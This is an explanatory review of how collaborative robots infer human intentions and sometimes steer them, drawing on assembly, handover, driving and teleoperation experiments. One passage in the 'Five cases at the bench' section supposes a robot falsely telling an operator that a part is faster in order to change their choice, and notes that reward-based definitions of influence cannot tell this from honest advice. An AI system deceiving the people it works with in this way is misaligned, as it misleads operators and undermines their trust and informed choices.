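# How robots can influence human intentions in collaborative work

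## Human intentions and how a robot infers them

Collaborative robots are built to share a task and a workspace with a person. They have to fit their movements around someone whose actions are not programmed, so engineers often give them software for intention inference, which uses the person's gaze, movement, force or earlier actions to estimate what the person means to do. The robot can then start helping before the person asks for help or announces a choice, which researchers call anticipatory assistance. This help can also change what the person does. Influence, in the broad sense, is a change in a person's choice or intention that the robot causes, and it may be a side effect of helping or something the designers wanted.

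Suppose an operator (the person who works with or directs the robot) is assembling a product at a bench with a robot arm. The base is finished, and the operator can take either part A or part B next without affecting the final product. The arm can fetch one part at a time and hold it within reach. If it fetches the part the operator was about to take, the operator saves a few seconds. If it fetches the other part, the operator can reach around the arm or use the part it is holding.

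### Desire, intention and action

An intention is a goal or course of action that a person has settled on. If the operator likes the idea of starting with A, perhaps because B is fiddly, but has not decided what to do, that is a desire.

Ordinary speakers distinguish desires from intentions quite consistently. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed that people do this by considering the content of the attitude, its role in reasoning and the degree of commitment. In press text, they found that verbs such as "intend" and "decide" referred to the agent's own actions in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for verbs such as "want" and "hope". For example, a person can want someone else to win a race but can hardly intend it. People also treat desires as inputs to deliberation and intentions as its result. When students filled in the missing verb in a sentence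 about a woman buying high-risk stock, 89% chose an intention verb if the purchase followed from her need for money, compared with 30% if she was still afraid of losing money on it.

This evidence concerns how people use the words, but philosophers have also argued over what an intention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Michael Bratman's view that even the strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act. For Bratman, intentions are plans that we tend to keep without reconsidering and that we reason from. For example, an operator who has settled on A goes and finds the screws that A needs. The plans are usually partial, so the same operator may not yet have decided which screw goes in first.

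Intention also differs from action. Someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and a camera pointed at that person would record no sign of the intention. An operator who intends to take A can also pick up B by mistake because the trays look alike. A robot's sensors detect the hand and the tray, and the robot has to infer the intention from that data.

### Kinds of intention

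*The human intention. A taxonomy attempt and its applications to robotics* (Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, 2026) classifies intentions along five dimensions taken from psychology and communication studies. One, conscious versus unconscious, matters mainly for habits. The other four are directly relevant to what a robot can change.

A *goal-oriented* intention is aimed at a result, and an *implementation* intention at a particular way of achieving it. The same intention can be either, depending on the timescale. Taking A before B is a means of finishing the product, but it is also the goal for the next half-minute. A robot arm that gets the operator to start with B may therefore change only the order of work, which is a much smaller influence than persuading the operator to give up a larger purpose.

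The two levels are also hard to tell apart from outside. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, studied people operating robot arms remotely and separated the current action from the "mission" it serves: grasping an apple does not reveal whether the apple is going on a plate or to a person. They asked general-purpose AI models to describe both from a few video frames and scored the answers by closeness in meaning to the correct description, with higher scores for closer matches. GPT-4o scored 0.56 on the action and 0.47 on the mission. A model that they trained on labelled robot recordings reached about 0.82 on both, so the mission is often recoverable, given the right training data. (Some assembly robots keep running estimates at both levels, an approach known as hierarchical intention tracking.)

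The second distinction is between *implicit* intentions, which an observer must infer from behaviour, and *explicit* ones, which a person states in words, gestures or some other agreed code. A robot can use both. In one system that Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu describe, a person and a robot carry a bar through a maze. A force sensor in the robot's wrist measures which way the person is pulling, and buttons on the handle let the person indicate the direction explicitly. The two signals can differ, either because people do not notice what their bodies are doing or because they are bluffing.

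*Short-term* intentions concern the current or next action, and *long-term* intentions concern the steps that depend on it. If the operator holds a screw and moves a hand toward a screwdriver, the short-term intention is to pick up the screwdriver and the long-term one is to tighten the screw. A robot that knows both can tell how much time it has to fetch the next piece. According to the taxonomy, the boundary between the two depends entirely on context, so "long-term" can mean twenty seconds in one paper and several weeks in another.

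Finally, an intention can be *individual* or *collective*. It is collective when the parties accept, openly or tacitly, that they are working toward a common result. This definition is partly figurative when applied to a robot, because it requires the robot to accept something, but it can describe the human literally. An operator who regards the assembly as a joint job expects to adjust to the robot arm, so changing plans to some extent is part of cooperating.

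Much of the robotics literature ignores these distinctions. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu found that papers define intention to suit the task. In handover studies it may be the point where the object will change hands, or the path the arm will follow. In carrying tasks it may be a destination or a velocity profile, and elsewhere the next object the person will pick up. In their 2023 review, *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis similarly concluded that most systems reduce intent to one of several goals, a position or one of a few strategies, while real intentions include conditional plans and weak preferences. A robot that "recognises intention" has usually identified which object a person was reaching for, and an experiment that reports a changed intention may have recorded only a changed trajectory.

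### Why robots infer, and from which signals

The simplest alternative to inferring a person's intentions is to ask, or to wait for an order. Hoffman and colleagues describe a person placing car parts for a robot to weld. The robot could wait for a command, or until the parts are in place, but it would be a better partner if it could work out which stage of the assembly the team had reached and where the next part was likely to go. Asking can also be impractical. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out that people often choose from a continuum, such as where exactly to set an object down, and cannot specify their choice precisely. They also cite earlier work in which having to spell out goals made collaboration worse. But inference cannot fully replace communication. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu cite a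 test of the bar-carrying robot in which people did not want the robot to infer everything and wanted a way to tell it things.

*A methodological framework and experimental protocol for proactive human–robot collaboration* (Escobar-Naranjo, García-Ávila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly protocol that uses a typical set of signals to infer a person's intentions. It combines signals from a depth camera, an eye tracker and a force sensor at the robot's wrist with the robot's joint positions and its previous action. The team had not yet run the protocol when they published it.

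Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how accurately software could use different signals to identify the part a person was reaching for. Five participants reached for the parts of a small gear assembly beside a robot arm, ten times for each part. The software was right 38% of the time using only the positions of objects in the scene, 43% using only gaze, 73% using only a motion sensor on the hand, and 76% using only body movement. With all four signals combined, it was right about 92% of the time.

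The low figure for gaze is a little surprising, since people tend to look before they reach. *Gaze2HOI* (2026), a system for forecasting hand movements from the wearer's point of view, relies on behavioural evidence that gaze gives cues to an intention before the hand fully shows it. The likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues estimated gaze from an ordinary camera image of the person's head and surroundings, without an eye tracker. There is probably also a trade-off between strength and timing, since a hand most of the way to a tray is strong evidence of intention, but it comes late.

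The 92% should also be treated with some care, because the participants picked up parts on instruction and did not have to choose between them, and the software had trained on other reaches by the same five people. The result shows that sensors can detect where a person is reaching when following an instruction. This would probably be harder with an operator hesitating between A and B.

### From signals to a prediction

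A *reward function* is the numerical score that a robot is built to maximise, or that it attributes to a person. In the protocol by Escobar-Naranjo and colleagues, the arm gains points for completing assembly steps and for starting a helpful action that leaves the operator with almost no idle time. It loses points for coming too close, moving jerkily, or acting on a wrong prediction. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next, for example "if A is likely enough, fetch A". A *human model* is the robot's internal prediction of how a person will respond to its actions. In the simplest human models, the person heads for the chosen part regardless of what the arm does.

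The Boltzmann-rational model, a common human model, assumes that a person pursues a reward function well but imperfectly. It gives every possible movement some probability, which rises exponentially with the movement's score. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) scores a movement by its length so far plus the distance remaining to the goal, with lower totals scoring better. Moving a hand straight toward tray A adds no extra distance if the operator wants A but is a detour if the operator wants B, so the model treats the movement as better evidence for A.

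The robot then combines this evidence with what it had to go on before. Suppose it starts with A and B equally likely, at 0.5 each. The operator's hand leaves the base and moves roughly toward tray A. According to the human model, an operator who wants A makes this movement with probability 0.8. An operator who wants B makes it with probability 0.4, since the trays are close together and the first part of the reach looks similar. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the movement under that goal, and divides by the total:

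belief in A = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 2/3

"Belief" here means the probability that the robot's software assigns to a goal. The 0.8 and 0.4 do not have to add up to one, because each assumes a different goal, and only their ratio matters. The movement is twice as likely under A, so the odds on A double from 1:1 to 2:1. A second, independent movement with the same ratio would raise the belief in A to 0.8, and a third to about 0.89. A movement equally likely under both goals would not change the belief. This happens often in assembly. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) note in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* that the steps for building a chair resemble those for a stool.

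The starting probabilities can matter as much as the reach. If the operator had begun with B in nine of the last ten products, and the robot gave A a starting probability of 0.1, the same movement would raise that probability only to 0.18, and the arm would fetch B. Hoffman and colleagues list this sensitivity among the weaknesses of Bayesian methods, along with their dependence on the designer's assumptions about people.

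The robot must also decide when to move. Many systems wait until the belief in one goal passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the arm in the example would stay still after the first movement and start moving after the second. Waiting can take up most of the task. In an experiment where people steered a robot arm to pick up bites of food, Javdani and colleagues found that a method of this kind took 29 seconds on average to reach its threshold and helped for only 31% of the time. Their own method acts earlier by choosing movements that are useful for several possible goals, such as bringing the fork closer to all the bites.

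### The assumption that the goal stays fixed

Both kinds of method usually assume that the person's goal does not change while the robot watches and acts. In Ghose and colleagues' model, people do not switch goals mid-task, though they may vary how they pursue them. Javdani and colleagues go further and assume that the robot's help changes neither users' goals nor their actions. They mention a more general model by Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which users may adopt a different goal because of the robot, but note that it is computationally intractable when positions and movements are continuous, so the assumption is made partly for convenience.

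If Bratman is right that people tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them, an operator who has decided what to do should not change their mind in the few seconds that a reach takes. However, Hoffman and colleagues warn that a robot cannot assume that human intentions are static, because people adapt to what the robot does.

The assumption looks weakest when the operator is undecided. In the worked example, the two-thirds probability expresses the robot's uncertainty about a choice the operator has supposedly already made, and the calculation doesn't include the possibility that the operator hasn't chosen. If the arm brings A at that point and an operator who would have been happy with either part takes it, the software counts the operator's movement toward A as further evidence that A was the goal all along, and records a correct prediction.

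## What counts as influencing an intention

If the operator takes A after the arm has brought it, the arm may have predicted that choice or caused it. Engineers who want robots to influence people need a definition that software can use. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives one in which the robot starts with an initial policy and the person with a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it has a higher expected cumulative reward than the initial one and if the person follows a policy different from the baseline when interacting with it. The expected cumulative reward is the score added up over the whole interaction, averaged over the ways the interaction could go.

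One example is an autonomous car whose reward depends on keeping a human driver at a safe speed. The car at first plans to stay in the right lane while the driver speeds in the left. If it merges into the left lane instead and the driver slows down, the car's reward increases and the driver's behavior changes, so the new policy is influential.

### Reward, behaviour and mutual dependence

Sagheb and colleagues restrict the definition to settings where the robot's reward depends on the person's actions, the person's reward depends on the robot's actions, and the person is willing to adjust. The assembly bench qualifies because the arm is rewarded when steps are finished and the operator works faster with the right part in reach. A robot sorting screws behind a fence, with nobody waiting for them, would not qualify.

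The robot's reward can rise while the person's falls. In one of the team's driving tests, the car scored better the more the human driver slowed down, but the driver earned points for making progress.

The definition includes the reward condition because people change their behaviour in many ways around a robot, and Sagheb and colleagues do not regard all of these changes as purposeful or meaningful. The condition also gives the designer something to maximise. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) gave an earlier, stricter definition that counted only actions that emerge from the robot's optimal policy. Under that definition, a robot with a mediocre planner could repeatedly change people's behaviour by cutting in front of them without this counting as influence. The newer definition requires only an improvement on the initial policy, so whether a robot counts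 as influencing people depends on which initial policy the designer picks.

The word "policy" in the behaviour condition is a problem, because a person can act differently while following the same rule. An operator who always takes the nearest part will take A if the arm has moved A closer and B if it has moved B closer, but the operator's policy is the same in both cases. Under a literal reading of the definition, the arm has therefore not influenced the operator. Sagheb and colleagues evidently mean something looser, because they also describe influence as a shift in the person's behaviour that helps the robot with its task. The cases below use the looser reading.

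### Five cases at the bench

Suppose the arm's initial policy is to stay parked until the operator asks for something, and an operator would start with B under that policy. B is then the *baseline choice*, which is what the person would have chosen if the robot had not acted as it did.

What the arm can change depends partly on how people form intentions. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu draw on models by the psychologists Fishbein and Ajzen, in which an intention comes from the person's beliefs about what an action will lead to, what other people expect, and how much control the person has.

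If the arm blocks B and the operator takes A, the operator's behaviour has changed, and so has their belief about control, because they can see that B is out of reach. They still prefer B and would go back to it if the arm moved away. It is less clear whether their intention has changed. They intend to take A while reaching for it, but if they planned all along to take B if possible and A otherwise, their intention has stayed the same.

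In the next case, the arm presents a screwdriver handle first and the operator grips it differently. Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality* with 22 people and five objects, including a screwdriver, a drill and scissors. In one condition, the robot held each object in a stable grasp that planning software had selected without regard to what the person would do next. In the other, it left the handle or other useful part free. People then used the object for a set task, such as giving a screw half a turn. When the useful part was free, they finished sooner and adjusted their grip less often, although they reached for the object no faster. Because the experimenters had assigned the tasks, the robot changed how people held the object but not their goal.

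In the case that matters most for anticipatory assistance, the arm starts towards part A and the operator then chooses A. If the operator had settled on B, they have dropped one intention and formed another, with both parts still available. They may have switched because they believe A will arrive sooner, or because they feel the team has already started on A. They still intend to finish the same product, so only the implementation intention has changed. If the operator had not settled on a part, the arm helped form an intention without replacing one.

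A spoken message influences an intention by changing what the operator believes. If the robot truthfully tells the operator that A is faster, an operator who cares about speed may decide to start with A. One who doesn't care, or already knew, will probably carry on as before. A false message has the same effect if the operator believes it, at least until the operator times both orders and finds out.

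| What the robot does | Behaviour | Belief | Intention | Lasting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks B | Takes A | B is out of reach for now | Changes, unless the plan was already conditional | No change |
| Presents the handle first | Grips the tool differently | No change needed | No change | No change |
| Starts towards A | Takes A | Perhaps that A will arrive sooner | Changes from B first to A first | No change from one occasion |
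| Truthfully says A is faster | Takes A | A is faster (true) | Changes from B first to A first | Possible preference for A first, based on speed |
| Falsely says A is faster | Takes A | A is faster (false) | Changes from B first to A first | Possible, until the operator notices |

Repeated interactions could have effects that a single one does not. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) describes a robot that learns how a person's strategy changes from one round to the next. If people tend to pick up whichever block the robot grasped last time, the robot can choose its block now so that they pick up a more useful one next round. Similarly, an operator at the bench might start today with whatever part the arm brought yesterday. That change outlasts a single action, but the operator may not like A any better than before.

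Under Sagheb and colleagues' definition, all five cases would be influence, provided the arm's reward increased each time. The definition does not distinguish the true message from the false one, since both can produce the same reward. Whether the false message is manipulation is a moral question outside the definition's scope. Presenting the screwdriver handle first is influence if the arm's reward includes how soon the operator finishes, but it may not be if the reward covers only how firmly the arm holds the tool, even though the operator's grip changes just as much.

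### Accidents and unchanged intentions

The definition excludes accidental influence that does not increase the robot's reward. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) simulated a factory inspection job in a laboratory and analysed the results of 42 students. The students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. The marks were correct for three blocks of images, but in the fourth block five defects were unmarked. Students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. No sensible reward for an inspection robot seems likely to increase when students miss defects, so this effect would not count as influence under Sagheb and colleagues' definition.

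It is doubtful whether the students' intentions changed. Both groups uncovered almost the boards' whole surface and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with a robot partner may have looked less attentively. Some may have decided to rely on the marks, while others may have come to rely on them without deciding to.

The reward condition also counts some accidental effects as influence. Suppose the arm starts returning to its parking position by the shortest route, which saves a second, and blocks B on the way. Its reward rises and the operator takes A, so the new policy counts as influential even though the route was chosen without regard to the operator. Sagheb and colleagues say elsewhere that the robot must benefit from the change in the operator's behaviour, but their formal definition requires only that the higher reward and the changed behaviour occur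 together.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test that handles this better. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose the operator would certainly take A whichever route the arm used. If a longer route would still be worse for the arm, the operator's choice was a side effect of saving time. If a longer route would be just as good, the arm blocked B to get the operator to take A.

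The definition's other problem is that it counts changes in behaviour even when the intention stays the same. For example, Ghose and colleagues' robot deliberately steers people towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. A cook making pancakes and a cook making muffins both mix batter, but later the one making pancakes reaches for a frying pan. The robot looks several steps ahead for actions that make such a point come sooner while still making progress on the meal. These actions change what the person does and help the robot, so they count as influence under Sagheb and colleagues' definition. But the robot steers the person only to find out their goal, which the model treats as fixed.

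*Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) models these two kinds of change separately. In its model, a person's next action depends on the current situation, the person's intention and the last few steps of the interaction. A robot can therefore change the action through the recent steps alone, as when the operator reaches around the arm to get B, or it can change the intention. In both cases, an observer sees only that the person's hand moves differently.

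An intention can also change without any effect on behaviour. A robot could convince the operator to start with A, and the operator could still pick up B out of habit. Under the definition, this would not count as influence.

In the broad sense, influence is any change in a person's choice or intention that the robot causes. This definition avoids these restrictions because it does not depend on the robot's reward. From here on, "influence" has this meaning unless the text names a narrower definition. The broad sense is less useful for programming a robot, and it includes some trivial changes, such as a different grip on a screwdriver. Any claim about influence therefore needs to specify whether behaviour, belief, intention or preference has changed.

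### Influence by design and by action

Sagheb and colleagues distinguish two ways robots can purposely influence people. *Influence by design* uses features such as a robot's appearance, posture or apparent gender to change how willing people are to collaborate. *Influence by action*, the subject of most of their work, comes from the behaviour the robot selects. At the bench, a friendly voice might make the operator readier to accept any suggestion, whereas a movement towards A favours A in particular. A spoken message can do both, because the choice of words is an action and the sound of the voice is part of the design.

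Studying the effect of a robot's actions usually calls for a different experiment from studying the effect of its appearance. A robot can head for A on one product and B on the next, so researchers can compare the same person's responses. Changing a robot's appearance between products without the person noticing is harder, so comparing groups may be easier. In Cymek and colleagues' experiment, the students in the team condition saw the robot's marks, but they also saw a photograph of the robot and the heading "Double-Check", and their instructions described the work as a team effort. The difference in missed defects therefore can't be attributed to the marks alone.

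### Estimating the baseline choice

Influence is the difference between what a person chose and what they would have chosen if the robot had not moved. Nobody can observe that second choice once the robot has moved, so every measurement of influence needs an estimate of it as a baseline.

Researchers can estimate a robot's influence by removing it, but the result may depend on whether they remove it from the task or from the room. Cymek and colleagues' "alone" group watched a demonstration of the robot and then worked while it appeared to inspect other boards behind a partition, so it was still in the room. This is a reasonable baseline for measuring the effect of working in a team. However, earlier research that they cite found that a robot's presence can itself affect how people perform, so a room without the robot might have produced a different result.

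Removing the robot also changes too much to isolate the effect of the arm heading for A, because the operator then has to fetch every part. A better comparison keeps the arm at the bench and changes what it does, for example by leaving it parked.

*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) compared several estimates of this kind using recorded traffic. The researchers trained software to predict how road users would move, edited the recordings, and measured how far the predictions shifted. Some edits deleted a vehicle's past movements, as if it had never been there. Others gave the vehicle different future movements or replaced its past movements with another feasible manoeuvre. Five people each chose the more interactive scene in each of 1,000 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to train a model that ranked all the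 scenes.

The best-performing method compared predictions from different altered pasts, and its ranking correlated at about 0.83 with the ranking from human judgements. Comparing predictions from altered pasts with predictions made after deleting a vehicle gave 0.81. Simple rules, such as the distance between vehicles, had correlations below 0.3. These figures measure agreement with people's impressions of interaction, and nobody knows what the recorded drivers would have done without the other vehicle. Unstable predictions caused most of the false positives. An assembly robot would face a similar difficulty if it estimated the baseline with a poor human model, especially if it had used the same model to choose its action.

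Another approach is to measure departure from the person's usual behaviour. An operator who started with B on nine of the last ten products and now takes A has departed from the pattern, but that operator takes A occasionally anyway. Suppose the arm heads for A on 20 products and the operator takes A on 12 of them, when the old rate predicts two. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but something else may have changed, such as the position of the trays. Also, if the arm was already active when researchers recorded the "usual" behaviour, the record will include any earlier influence.

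Researchers can also ask people directly, as Sagheb and colleagues did when they asked drivers how much they agreed that they had changed their inputs because of the autonomous car. This relies on drivers' own sense of what they would otherwise have done, and people may not notice a change. The students in Cymek and colleagues' study, for example, rated their effort as high even when they worked with the robot and missed more defects.

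Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, used a measure called transfer entropy, which tests whether a robot's earlier actions help to predict what the person does next:

transfer entropy = uncertainty without the robot's earlier actions − uncertainty with them

Both predictions also use the person's recent movements and the robot's last half-second of movement. If the value is positive, the earlier actions count as influential, whether or not the robot gains anything. Six people chatted with someone who appeared on a tablet mounted on a wheeled robot and drove the robot remotely. In about 15 minutes of data, people tended to step back after the robot had finished moving closer and step forward as soon as it began to back away. The robot's turning on the spot made little difference to how far away they stood.

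An action can predict a person's movement without causing it, and Jiang and colleagues suggest trying methods better suited to causal reasoning. Mistaking prediction for causation is a serious problem with anticipatory robots. Suppose the arm's software detects the operator looking at A, and the arm starts moving before the operator's hand does. The arm's movement then helps to predict the hand's movement, so transfer entropy calculated from their positions could be positive even though the operator had already chosen A. A robot that infers intentions very well could therefore appear to have a strong influence on them. To distinguish inference from influence, researchers could send the arm towards A or B at random and record whether the operator's choices follow it.

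## Whether anticipatory help changes the choice

A robot arm that starts moving before a person has chosen could affect what the person chooses. Newman, Biswas and colleagues tested this in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (2020) by seating participants across a table from an arm, with three bins of wrapped sweets between them. Participants looked at the bins and pressed a button to choose one. The arm then handed them a bin, and they kept a sweet from it.

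Each participant did this three times. In the first two rounds, a practice and a control, the arm stayed still until the person pressed the button. In the third round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions, with 33 people in each. In the collaborative condition, the arm moved towards the bin that the person's gaze favoured most. In the adversarial condition, it moved towards the bin their gaze favoured least, and in the no-movement condition it stayed still as before. People had five seconds to look before the arm moved, and the buttons lit up only after it had stopped. (The paper reports 118 recruits and 21 exclusions, which would leave 97 people, but its analysis covers 99.)

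### Measuring an intention without changing it

To find out whether the arm had changed anyone's mind, the researchers needed to know what people intended before it moved. But asking people what they intend can change their intention. Someone wavering between two bins has to settle on one to answer, and may then feel bound by the answer. Asking afterwards is not much better, because people may invent a reason for what they have just done. Newman and colleagues call this an observer's paradox and note that it is worse when people know someone is observing them.

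The researchers therefore waited until the end to ask people about their reasons, and estimated preferences from gaze. The software counted how often a person looked at each bin, gave recent looks more weight, and ignored looks at the robot. Earlier research had found that people look at things differently when they wear an eye tracker, so the researchers used a discreet tracking bar made for computer screens. They advertised the study as a "handover game" to draw attention away from the early movement, and showed each person only one such movement so that it was always new. Participants kept the sweets, which gave them a reason to choose what they really wanted. Most did not know the brand, so few already had a favourite.

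The software estimated which bin people wanted without asking them, and its estimates were poor. In the control round, its top-ranked bin matched the person's choice 44% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It was better at ruling a bin out, as the choice was among its top two 80% of the time, compared with 66% by chance. In the third round, among people for whom the robot arm again stayed still, the accuracy of its top choice dropped to about 33%, the level of chance. Some participants wrote that they had picked bins in different positions to see whether the arm could reach them all. Presenting the task as a "handover game" may have encouraged this.

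Timing probably explains much of the rest. Participants took an average of 3.9 seconds to choose after the buttons lit up. The researchers later trained a better model on the study's gaze data. Its predictions were about 90% accurate 1.5 seconds before the button press, but only 54% accurate when based on gaze from before the buttons lit up. Many people had probably not decided when the arm started moving. By the better model's ranking, the arm had moved towards the top-ranked bin for only 17 of the 33 people in the collaborative condition, and towards the lowest-ranked bin for seven of them. Regrouping the participants to match this ranking did not significantly change the results.

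### What people chose and what they said

In the collaborative condition, 42% of participants chose the bin that the arm had moved towards. In the comparison group, whose arm did not move, about 33% chose the bin it would have moved towards. The difference is not statistically significant. Because the groups were small, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 14 percentage points lower to 32 higher, so the experiment could not rule out either a large effect or no effect. The adversarial movement made no significant difference either.

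People did accept the arm's suggestion significantly more often in the collaborative condition than in the adversarial one (p = 0.028). But this would happen even if the movement influenced nobody, because the collaborative arm headed for bins that people already seemed to like. (The chi-squared value beside this result, 0.242, would normally go with a p-value of about 0.6, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.)

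People's gaze gave some signs that they reconsidered. After an adversarial movement, gaze became a much worse guide to a person's eventual choice and recovered only towards the end of the round. When the arm stayed still, gaze became steadily more informative. Newman and colleagues suggest that the movement made people start deciding again, but people might also look at a bin simply because an arm is hovering near it. The paper reports no significance test for the gaze pattern.

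Some participants described their thinking in an optional comments box. One felt the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, so they took a different bin from the one they had originally wanted. Another briefly considered switching away from the bin the arm had moved to, but stayed with it to make the robot's job easier. A third said the robot had definitely influenced their decision, but also that they would have chosen the same sweet anyway. These comments don't show how common each reaction was.

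Counting accepted suggestions can miss some of the arm's influence. If some people follow the arm and equally many avoid it, the count stays the same even though the arm has changed what both groups chose. The non-significant result therefore concerns only the arm's net effect and doesn't show how many people it influenced.

### Robots that move in order to change a plan

The arm in the sweets experiment moved because of a prediction, but other researchers have moved robots specifically to change what someone was doing. Durdu, Erkmen and Erkmen (2016), in *Estimating and reshaping human intention via human–robot interaction*, observed people in a room with a bookshelf, a worktable, a coffee machine and two mobile robots, one shaped like a chair and the other like a small set of steps. Software used camera images of a person's position and posture to estimate which of four things the person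 intended to do: get a book, rest at the table, get coffee or explore the robots. It then compared its estimates from before and after a robot moved. In the paper's main example, a participant is busy at the worktable when the steps move near the bookshelf. Shortly afterwards, the participant gets up to fetch a book, as the researchers intended.

Newman and colleagues say this study reshaped the intentions of 68% of its 15 participants. The original did test 15 people, but the 68% figure does not appear in its text, and 68% of 15 is 10.2 people. The figure may come from a chart of how well the reshaping worked over time, in which case it would be some kind of average. Durdu and colleagues write only that the method failed with some participants, a few of whom did not respond to the robots at all. They do support the point about familiarity, reporting that once participants had come to understand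 the robots, most did not easily change their intentions when a robot moved.

Even a confirmed 68% would be hard to interpret, because the paper describes no control group. People in a room with books and coffee eventually get up from the table anyway. Someone who walks over to see why a set of steps has just moved will also end up near the bookshelf and may then pick up a book. The researchers watched the videos with participants afterwards to check the software's estimates, which helps, but people's later accounts of their intentions can be unreliable.

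It is also unclear how much of the influence came from the robots' software. In an earlier report on the same set-up, Durdu, Erkmen and colleagues (2011) tested 15 students while the experimenter controlled the robots. Görür (2014), in *Reshaping Human Intentions by Autonomous Sociable Robot Moves*, a thesis from the same group, adds that the experimenter used a joystick and that the software estimated intentions afterwards from the recordings. A person therefore decided where and when to send the robots.

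Görür automated that judgement. The new system classed people as "confident" if they headed towards a robot that had just moved, and as "suspicious" if they did not. With a suspicious person, the robot first moved close to what the person was already doing, to arouse curiosity. It waited until the person approached before heading for the place that matched the desired intention. If these methods work by arousing curiosity, that could explain why they work less well on people who already know what the robots do.

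*Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to collaborative work. A person carried an object towards one of four delivery points, and a wheeled robot with a humanoid torso came to meet them. Each of the 30 participants did four trials with each of three robot behaviours. The reactive robot headed for where the person was, and the anticipatory robot headed for where its software predicted the person would be over the next 2.5 seconds. The proactive robot headed for a compromise between the delivery point the person seemed to be heading for and the one closest to the robot, so that its path hinted at a better meeting place. If the person kept going the other way, the robot could slow down and ask aloud which of the two points they preferred.

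In 54% of the proactive trials that the researchers classified, people started towards an outer point, then switched to one closer to the robot without any spoken prompt. In 30%, the robot gave way and went to the point the person was heading for, and in 16% it slowed down and asked. Participants rated the proactive robot as having more influence on their decisions than the other two robots, although some of them had heard it ask.

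The 54% may not be the share of people who gave up an outer point, because the paper describes it as a share of the trials to the two points closer to the robot. There is also no baseline, since the paper does not report how often people changed course with the reactive and anticipatory robots. Obstacles stood between the delivery points, so a person who set off towards one point may only have been walking round an obstacle to reach another. The researchers had also indicated which point each person should walk to. Anyone who switched was therefore departing from an instruction, which tells us little about whether they would have given up something they wanted.

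The proactive trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average, even though Bo and colleagues list efficiency among the benefits. Participants did not seem to mind, since they gave the robot's speed the same median rating in all three conditions and rated the proactive robot highest for proposing good solutions.

### A preference picked up at the controls

Robot operators may be open to another kind of influence. Kubota, Ogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Alignment of the attitude of teleoperators with that of a semi-autonomous android*, asked 45 people at Osaka University, mostly students, to rank ten paintings by Monet. Each participant then watched on a monitor as a humanlike android spent about six minutes recommending their sixth-ranked painting to a man. While the android talked, 15 participants held down a button that made it smile, 15 held down one that made its hand move slightly, and 15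 held down one that only marked the recording. The android made the remaining movements automatically, so all three groups saw the same thing.

After a 15-minute filler task, the participants ranked the paintings again. The recommended painting rose by an average of 1.33 places among people who controlled the smile and 1.53 places among those who controlled the hand. It fell by 0.07 places among those who only watched. Both operating groups differed significantly from the watching group, by about one standard deviation. Hearing the recommendation alone seems to have had no effect on average, but adding a small hand movement did.

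Kubota and colleagues explain this with self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes partly from their behaviour. The operators may have come to treat the android's praise for the painting as their own. Alternatively, they may simply have wanted the recommendation to succeed. The researchers had told the operators that their button presses could make the android's behaviour more natural, but had told the watchers that they were collecting data for future development.

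Unlike the other experiments, this one measured a preference, and the change lasted at least through the filler task. Kubota and colleagues suggest that whoever runs such a robot may have to warn operators about the effect and get their consent. It is not known whether something similar happens to an operator who works an arm's gripper while software picks the part. Unlike an industrial arm, the android looked human and explained why it liked the painting.

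### Small samples and low stakes

These experiments took place in laboratories, with between 15 and 99 participants making choices that hardly mattered to them. People with weak preferences have little reason to resist a suggestion, so the experiments may overstate how easily a robot could sway an operator who knows that B has to go in first. They may also understate the arm's influence at an assembly bench, where taking the part it is already holding saves time. The participants who chose sweets had little reason to follow the arm, because it would fetch whichever bin they picked.

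The choice between parts A and B in the bench example resembles the choice of sweets in one respect, since which part comes first does not affect the product. For such choices, it is reasonable to expect an early movement to make some people reconsider and a few switch, in either direction. The experiments do not provide a switching rate that can be applied to a factory. They also provide very little evidence about choices where a mistake would be serious, because none of them included such a choice.

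### Predictions that help make themselves true

Even a small influence can inflate a robot's recorded accuracy if the robot judges its predictions by what people end up doing. Suppose, in an illustrative case, that the arm predicts A and fetches it for 300 products in a row, and the operator initially intended to start with A on 200 of them. The prediction matches the initial intention 67% of the time. The operator intended to start with B on the other 100 products but switches to A on 30 of them because the arm has already brought it. The operator therefore takes A 230 times, and the robot records an accuracy of about 77%.

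The general formula is:

recorded accuracy = q + (1 − q) × s

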